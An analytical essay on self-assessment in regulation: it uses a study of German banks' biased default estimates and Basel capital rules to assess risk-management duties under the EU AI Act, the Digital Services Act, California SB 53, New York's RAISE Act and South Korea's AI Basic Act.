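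Under the standard approach, a bank needs €8 of capital for every €100 it lends without collateral to a typical company. An international agreement called Basel II, which took effect in Germany in 2007, let banks use their own models instead. These models estimate the probability that the borrower will default within a year, and a formula converts that estimate into a capital requirement. For a default probability of 0.38%, the bank needs about €5.20 per €100. If the estimate rises to 0.54%, it needs about €6.10.

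Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, compared such estimates with what happened to the loans. Of the 1,603 German banks in their data, 45 adopted the new approach. The supervisor had to approve each model before a bank could use it to set its capital requirements, so for several years a bank had some loans under the new rules and others not yet under them. The bank estimated default probabilities for both groups, but only the estimates for the first group affected its capital requirements.

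From 2008 to 2012, the banks predicted on average that 1.8% of the loans under the new rules would default within a year. The actual rate was between 2.1% and 3.0%, and it exceeded the prediction every year. For loans not yet moved to the new rules, the prediction was close in the first year and slightly too high afterwards. Both groups of loans went through the financial crisis, so the crisis alone can't explain the error.

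The two groups might still have contained different kinds of borrower. Behn and colleagues therefore looked at companies that had borrowed from two of these banks, where one loan was under the new rules and the other had yet to move to them. Both banks estimated the same company's chance of defaulting in the coming year. The estimate was 22% to 29% lower when it determined how much capital the bank had to hold.

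The error was also largest where the banks had most to gain. Under the formula, lowering an estimate saves the most capital on the safest loans. Among the quarter of loans that the banks rated safest, they predicted that 0.06% would default, and 0.53% did. Banks with little spare capital gave lower estimates for the same company than better-capitalised banks did. If the formula had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%.

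Behn and colleagues found that the problem was concentrated in new loans. Loans made in the year after the reform defaulted more often, relative to the banks' estimates, than loans made in the year before. When an existing borrower's loan moved to the new rules, the estimate did not drop significantly. Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud. One possible reason for the pattern is that loan officers left out unfavourable information that is hard to verify, such as doubts about a borrower's managers. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans under the new rules, which suggests that they knew these loans were riskier than the models implied. The interest-rate evidence is weaker, because the researchers had to infer the rates and could do so for only a small share of the loans.

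Skalt, Brinker and Pleil suspected that companies play down the risks they create for others, but had no measurements. The bank study provides measurements that are hard to explain without self-interest. It also shows that a firm's assessments can be heavily biased even if the firm isn't lying. Kieslich and colleagues similarly argue that AI companies' freedom to organise their own assessments lets them avoid basic questions about values, consciously or not.

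The models were still slightly better than those awaiting approval at predicting which borrowers would default. Self-interest affected the size of the estimates more than the ranking of borrowers, much as the teams at the ammonia plant agreed more on rankings than on frequencies.

### The same portfolio and later limits

The Basel Committee, the group of central banks and supervisors that writes the international rules, found a similar pattern in a 2013 study that asked 32 large banks to rate the same borrowers. The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but differed on how risky they were. As a result, a bank with a capital ratio of 10% by a common benchmark could have reported a ratio from about 8% to 12%, although most banks fell within a narrower range. Supervisors can't tell from such an exercise which bank is right, but they can run it without waiting for a default and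 use the results to decide whose model to examine first.

Regulators later limited banks' use of their own models. A bank's capital requirement is based on its total risk-weighted assets, and under the final version of Basel III, agreed in 2017, its models can't reduce that total below 72.5% of what the standard approach would give. For loans to large companies, banks may no longer use their own estimates of how much they would lose after a default. Banks must also assume a default probability of at least 0.05% for company loans, though this is less than a tenth of the actual default rate among the loans that German banks rated safest.

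The 72.5% floor is the most useful of these limits for other industries, because it works even if the supervisor can't find the error in a model. But it makes a bank whose loans really are very safe hold more capital than it needs, which gives the bank less reason to seek out such loans. Behn and colleagues favour simpler rules with less discretion, but they did not calculate whether the benefits of the banks' models, such as additional lending, outweighed the harm.

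### Online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act extends management-based regulation to harms that are much harder to count than defaults. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess each year how their services could contribute to harms such as the spread of illegal content, damage to elections or harm to children's wellbeing, and then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce these risks. Independent auditors check their compliance every year, and the European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

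The platforms choose and pay these auditors. Coglianese and Lazer warned about this arrangement in other industries, because an auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. The regulator then has to oversee the auditor as well as the firm.

An auditor also has little to compare a platform's estimate with. If a bank predicts that 1% of its borrowers will default, the auditor can compare that with the actual defaults within a year. But no later event can show whether a platform's recommendations posed a low risk to an election, because nobody can observe the same election without the platform. Outsiders can at least study what the platform recommended and to whom, provided they can get the data. The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million for X in December 2025, was partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data, but did not concern the quality of X's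 risk assessments.

### Which of these conditions AI meets

Self-assessment can fail even where regulators have expert staff and results they can check. German bank supervisors had both. They examined every model in advance, and banks had to test their models each year against actual defaults, yet the estimates stayed too low for five years. These conditions did let researchers discover the bias. The banks differed from the factories mainly in what they gained from a low estimate.

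| Case | What a low estimate gains the firm | What can reveal an error later | What it can be compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution planning | Little, since the duty is to plan | Toxic releases, which plants report themselves | Similar plants in other states |
| Bank models | A lower capital requirement | Loan defaults within a year | Another bank's estimate for the same borrower |
| Ranking tool | Fewer safety measures and earlier sales | Qualified people among the rejected applicants, if someone looks | Other tools given the same applications |
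| Frontier AI model | Weaker safeguards and an earlier release | Minor incidents, but rarely catastrophes | A few other models, which differ in many ways |

Like the banks in the first column, both AI developers benefit from low risk estimates. The software company can sell its tool only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable, and the frontier developer can avoid stronger safeguards by finding that its model is below a capability threshold. The bank study is therefore a reason to expect low estimates from both, though it doesn't show how low they would be.

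The ranking tool's error rate is easier to check. If the company says the tool wrongly ranks 3% of applicants low, and the true figure is 4%, recruiters could usually detect the difference by rereading about 2,500 randomly chosen applications. A regulator could also copy the Basel Committee's exercise by giving every provider of hiring tools the same applications and asking each to predict its tool's error rate for both groups. Independent recruiters would then establish the actual rates. The regulator would learn which providers' tools make more mistakes and which providers underestimate their error rates, and these may be different providers.

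Frontier developers have no comparable record for the worst harms. Suppose ten developers each put their yearly chance of causing a catastrophe at 1%, and the true figure for each is 3%. Even if their risks are independent, five years could pass without a catastrophe with a probability of 22%, and waiting for better data would mean risking one. A regulator can check smaller predictions sooner, such as how often attackers will get past a filter or how often an AI agent will exceed its permissions. Good predictions about these would be some evidence of a developer's skill and honesty, but weaker evidence that its estimate of catastrophic risk is right, because a catastrophe may have quite different causes.

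Expert supervision of AI is only partial. The UK AI Security Institute employs specialists who can test frontier models, but it can't stop a company from releasing one. The law allows large fines, but as the food inspections showed, they matter only if someone can recognise a bad plan.

A regulator that can't recognise one could still borrow the idea behind the 72.5% floor and require some measures regardless of the company's own estimate. For example, it could require providers of hiring tools to reread 150 low-ranked applications each year. Providers that rated their risk as negligible would have to do this too, so they would gain less from the low rating. The rule would waste a few hours at companies whose risk really is negligible.

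## Risk management as a legal duty for AI companies

To check whether a provider has reread 150 low-ranked applications, an inspector can ask for the records and count them. Most duties in the EU AI Act are harder to check. The provider has to look for "reasonably foreseeable" risks, take "appropriate" measures and continue until the remaining risk is "acceptable". An inspector who disagrees with the provider about one of these terms still has to show that the provider broke the law.

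### What an inspector can fault

An inspector at the company that sells the ranking tool might find a missing step, a poor reason or a wrong result. A step is missing if the company did not set an error limit before testing. A reason is poor if the company concludes from 30 errors in 1,000 applications that the tool wrongly ranks at most 3.5% of group B low, when the true rate could be 4.3%. The result is wrong if the tool does more harm to group B than is acceptable, even though the company took every step and gave sensible reasons.

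The Act gives market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police products on sale, some power over identifying, assessing and mitigating risks. Article 83 deals with formal defects, such as missing technical documentation or failure to register the system in the EU database. Finding these takes hardly any judgement. The authority orders the provider to correct the defect and can have the system withdrawn if the provider doesn't.

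Under Article 79, an authority with sufficient reason to think that a system presents a risk must evaluate it against all the Act's requirements. The inspector can then examine the provider's reasons as well as its paperwork. According to the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*, authorities can obtain a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, so an inspector could recalculate the error rate for group B. But the inspector would find it much harder to fault the provider for treating an error against group B as no worse than one against group A, because nothing in the data contradicts that choice.

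The European Commission's *Article 82* allows an authority to order changes to a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest. Article 79 defines this more narrowly than the ordinary sense of risk, which would cover almost every system. It borrows its definition from a 2019 EU regulation, under which a product presents a risk only if its potential harm exceeds what is "reasonable and acceptable" for its intended purpose. The authority can therefore replace the provider's judgement about acceptable risk with its own, although it too has to interpret the undefined word "acceptable".

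### Who decides what under the AI Act

The EU's legislators made the first choices by banning some uses of AI and listing others as high-risk, so a software company can't argue that hiring tools in general are harmless. The Commission can amend the high-risk list, and in 2026 it issued draft guidelines on how to apply the list. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026) summarises these guidelines.

A provider may still judge that its system is an exception, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains that the provider must document this assessment before selling the system, and that authorities may ask to see it. Cooley, another law firm, reports that the Commission wanted to exempt these providers from registering their systems, but Parliament and the member states kept a simplified registration. Keeping it was sensible, because without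 a register an authority would hardly know whose assessment to request. The ranking tool can't use the exception, since a listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk.

The provider then makes most of the choices described in earlier sections. The Act sets no numerical limits for harms such as bias or invasion of privacy, as Teichmann notes in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*. Developers make the design choices, and Teichmann expects standards bodies and regulators to work out metrics and acceptable levels over time.

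The provider of a hiring tool also checks its own work. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of systems in seven of the eight areas on the high-risk list use a procedure called internal control, which involves no outside assessor. These areas include employment, education, policing and border control. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps. The provider verifies its quality management system, examines its technical documentation to assess whether the system complies, and confirms that its development process matches that documentation. It then signs a declaration that the system meets the Act's requirements.

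Independent assessors, known as notified bodies, have a smaller role. They assess products that already need outside approval under other EU laws, such as medical devices, and biometric systems, such as face recognition, when the provider has not fully applied harmonised standards. If the police or asylum authorities will use a biometric system that needs this assessment, the market surveillance authority assesses it instead.

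Courts ultimately decide what the Act means. A provider can challenge an authority's order before a national court, which can ask the EU's Court of Justice to interpret a term such as "acceptable". But the duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, so providers have no case law on Article 9 to guide them.

### New dates and unfinished standards

The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed those duties. For stand-alone systems such as the ranking tool, the deadline moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities. Lewis Silkin stresses that the underlying duties, including risk management,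 have not changed.

Some providers can delay the duties for longer. Cooley explains that a provider that lawfully sells a system before the deadline can keep selling the same design afterwards without meeting the new requirements. The software company could launch its tool in November 2027 and keep the design unchanged. The full duties apply once it makes a significant change, so someone has to judge whether retraining the tool on a new year of hiring decisions counts as one.

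A harmonised standard would give providers firmer guidance. Once the European Commission has approved a standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider that follows it has met the law. The Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* limits this "presumption of conformity" to the requirements that the standard covers. A standard on record-keeping, for example, would not help the company show that its tool treats group B acceptably.

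The most important standard for Article 9, prEN 18228 on AI risk management, is still a draft. CEN-CENELEC sent it out for comment and a vote by national members in May 2026 and projects publication on 30 March 2027. A provider that follows the draft now gets no presumption of conformity. Drafts on bias, data quality and human oversight were also unfinished in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg.

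CEN-CENELEC have finished one standard for the Act, EN 18286 on quality management. It covers how a company organises its compliance but does not settle which risks the company may accept. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that the standard was adopted on 12 July 2026 and applies from 14 October, after citation in the Official Journal. If the risk management standard also needs about three months between publication and citation, providers will have roughly five months to use it before their duties begin.

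CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that the organisations can save time by skipping the final vote if the members' first vote is favourable, in which case comments from the consultation wait for the next edition. A clause in the risk management draft could therefore take effect even if a trade union had raised a valid objection to it. The law firm CMS reports that several members of the technical committee warned that faster procedures could undermine consensus.

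Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate this work and that the public can't find out who the experts work for. The European Commission replied that seven of its officials are registered as observers on the committee and that it can refuse to endorse a standard. But it may not interfere with the technical content of a standard that meets the legal requirements. It had also said earlier that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations.

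The draft, like the Act, leaves the provider to decide what level of risk is acceptable, so the committee's secrecy matters less than it would if the committee were setting limits on discrimination. Teichmann expects standards to set acceptable levels of risk. That may happen later, but this draft doesn't set any.

### California, New York and South Korea

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers fewer companies and harms than the AI Act. Its main duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

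SB 53 lets developers choose their own thresholds, tests and safeguards, but they have to follow the framework they publish and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can therefore sue a developer for skipping a test it promised, but not for promising too little, which gives developers a reason to promise less. Developers can also change their framework, as long as they publish any material change and their reasons for it within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of yearly revenue for any company large enough to face these duties.

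The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so the attorney general could have contested the release itself. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the law close to California's. Developers have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The agreed start date was 1 January 2027, and the penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

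South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, resembles the EU's law more closely. It would cover the ranking tool because hiring is one of its "high-impact" uses. The company would need a risk management plan, a way to explain the tool's results, protections for users and human supervision. The science ministry can investigate and order corrections, but the fine for ignoring an order is at most 30 million won (about $20,000). The ministry also announced a grace period of at least a year on fines.

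| Law | What the developer decides | What an authority can contest |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Criteria, estimates and measures | Missing documents, breaches of any requirement, and unacceptable risk from a compliant system |
| California, SB 53 | Thresholds, tests and safeguards | A missing framework or report, a breach of the framework, and false statements |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | Missing reports and false statements |
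| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Most of the content of the risk management plan | Missing or inadequate measures |

Of these laws, the AI Act most clearly allows an authority to reject a result even when the company has followed every procedure. It also allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of the duties on high-risk systems. Europe and California differ in a similar way on frontier developers. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's duties on them since 2 August 2026, and it can dispute a developer's reasons for finding a systemic risk acceptable. California's attorney general can mainly compare what a developer did with what it said it would do.

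### Whether risk regulation suits AI

One group of legal scholars accepts risk regulation but thinks the AI Act isn't risk-based enough. They object that the Act doesn't make providers weigh a system's benefits against its risks, and that political bargaining shaped the high-risk list more than evidence did. The list can also cover a harmless tool because of the sector it is used in. These scholars want the Commission to use guidelines, standards and its power to amend the list to match the duties more closely to the actual danger.

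The complaint about evidence is fair, but judging every system case by case would give providers more discretion. Before a product goes on sale, usually only the provider knows enough to judge its risk, and the provider benefits from a low estimate. The fixed list is crude, but it prevents providers from deciding for themselves whether the rules apply to them.

Margot Kaminski argues in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023) that treating harm as a risk to manage is itself a choice, and that it settles some disputed questions before any assessment starts. Risk regulation is usually aimed at fixing a technology so that people can use it, and seldom at deciding whether they should use it at all. It works best on harms that people can count, can make policy decisions look technical, and usually doesn't compensate people who are harmed. Article 9 fits this description fairly well. The company must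 ask how many job applicants its tool ranks wrongly, but no step requires it to ask whether software should rank them.

Karen Yeung and Lee Bygrave doubt that fundamental rights fit a method that grades harms by severity. In work on EU data protection law, they argue that violations of rights can differ in scale and in how much someone is to blame, but that nobody can simply rank them from trivial to serious, because an action is either lawful or unlawful. If the ranking tool discriminates unlawfully against 40 people, the company can't defend itself by saying that 40 out of 10,000 is a low score.

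CEN-CENELEC's draft addresses part of this objection. It counts any interference with a right as a harm, even if the person suffers no loss and never finds out. It also separates absolute rights, which nobody may ever limit, from qualified rights, which others may limit under certain conditions. This is better than a single scale from 1 to 5, but the company has to decide whether those conditions are met, which a judge would normally do.

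Even so, the contrast between rights and risk management is less sharp than Yeung and Bygrave suggest. Before a court decides whether a hiring practice discriminates indirectly, it often asks whether the practice serves a legitimate aim and whether a less harmful practice would achieve it. Risk managers compare measures in a similar way. The important difference is that a judge has no commercial interest in the outcome, unlike a company assessing the risks of its own product.

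Coglianese and Crum make a practical case for management-based rules, arguing that AI changes too fast for fixed ones. Both their argument and Kaminski's objection can be right, because a legislator can first decide which uses to allow and then ask providers to manage the risks of those uses.

Skalt and colleagues similarly advise keeping risk management but taking more care over what to ban outright. They also warn that a system can outlast the purpose that justified it. Once the police have installed cameras to find missing children, they can use them just as easily to find political dissidents, and only the law prevents them from doing so.

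Their example of lie detectors for asylum seekers remains a good one under the final Act, which classes these systems as high-risk but doesn't ban them. They belong to one of the seven areas in which providers check themselves. Recruiters can find a ranking tool's mistakes by rereading a sample of rejected applications, but border officials often can't establish whether an asylum seeker was telling the truth. Neither the provider nor an inspector therefore has a reliable way to measure how often the lie detector is wrong. The case for a ban is much stronger when nobody can check the result and a mistake could send someone back to danger.

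### Ways to limit discretion

Legislators and regulators can narrow the provider's choices in several ways. For each, the table shows what an inspector (or a court, in the last case) could find wrong with the ranking tool.

| Limit on discretion | Possible finding | Kind of fault |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on software that ranks applicants | The company sells the tool | Wrong result |
| Regulator's limit of 3.5% errors in each group | The tool wrongly ranks 4% of group B low | Wrong result |
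| Common standard | The company never looked for foreseeable misuse | Missing step |
| Independent assessor | The company's sample is too small to support its claim | Poor reason |
| Mandatory written reasons | The company rejected a better CV reader as too expensive but gave no figures | Poor reason |
| Publication | The company published the overall error rate but not the rate for each group | Missing step |
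| Liability | An applicant lost an interview because of their group | Wrong result |

A ban is the firmest limit, because the inspector doesn't need to estimate any risk. But it removes useful products. Banning the ranking tool would lead to 50 more mistakes a year, because recruiters make more mistakes without it. Someone who objects to automated ranking in principle might accept that.

Bans can also require judgement. From 2 December 2026, the Digital Omnibus prohibits AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Cooley explain that the ban covers systems intended for this purpose, and others that produce such images in a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible way without "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The developer of a general image generator therefore still has to judge whether its filters are good enough.

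If a regulator sets a numerical limit, providers can no longer choose a convenient one. US agencies adopted a well-known example in 1978, the "four-fifths" rule of thumb, which treats a group's selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The earlier interview rates of 11% for group A and 8.5% for group B give a ratio of 77%, which fails the test even though qualified people in both groups had the same chance. A numerical limit makes enforcement easier only because it settles which kind of equality counts, and it may suit some jobs badly.

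With common standards, companies do not each have to invent their own method, and inspectors can compare providers. The main drawback is that standards take a long time to develop. The Council of the European Union records that the Commission first requested standards for the Act in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025 that later moved to August 2026. If CEN-CENELEC publish the risk management standard in March 2027, it will have taken almost four years.

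An independent assessor can challenge a provider's reasons before anyone suffers harm, but assessments are expensive for small companies. If an assessment cost €50,000, a provider with 50 customers would have to recover €1,000 from each, and one with five customers €10,000. The assessor also needs to be independent in practice, which is doubtful if the provider chooses and pays it, as online platforms do with their auditors.

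Requiring a provider to record its reasons costs relatively little, and it helps an inspector most when the law requires the provider to justify a specific choice. Under the Digital Omnibus, for example, providers may process sensitive personal data to detect bias only where this is strictly necessary. If a software company stores every applicant's disability status, an inspector can ask why a smaller sample of volunteers would not have been enough. However, a company can decide first and write the reasons later. Its lawyers may also prefer vague reasons, since a candid record of doubts could help an applicant who sues.

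Publication lets people outside the authority look for mistakes. Applicants might notice that the company's tests included no scanned CVs, and researchers could recalculate its error rates. But publishing details of a filter can also help people evade it or expose trade secrets. SB 53 lets developers redact passages for reasons such as trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety, if they explain the redactions as far as those concerns permit. That is a reasonable compromise, although readers can't tell whether a redaction was justified.

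Liability makes a company pay for actual harm, so it doesn't depend on a regulator foreseeing every danger. It works badly as the only safeguard for the ranking tool, because applicants rarely learn why they didn't get an interview. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but it compensates losses such as injury, damaged property and destroyed data, not discrimination by itself. A rejected applicant would therefore have to rely on discrimination law and would usually sue the employer.

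Judges also see a case after the harm has happened, when the danger looks more obvious than it did before. Some legal scholars would therefore borrow the business judgment rule from company law. Courts would ask whether the provider decided carefully, in good faith and on adequate information, and would not fault a decision merely because it turned out badly. This would protect honest companies from hindsight, but it could also protect companies like the German banks, whose models had passed official review but underestimated their losses for years. A court could reduce that risk by examining the tool's actual error rates alongside the provider's file and asking why the provider had not corrected its estimate once those rates were available.
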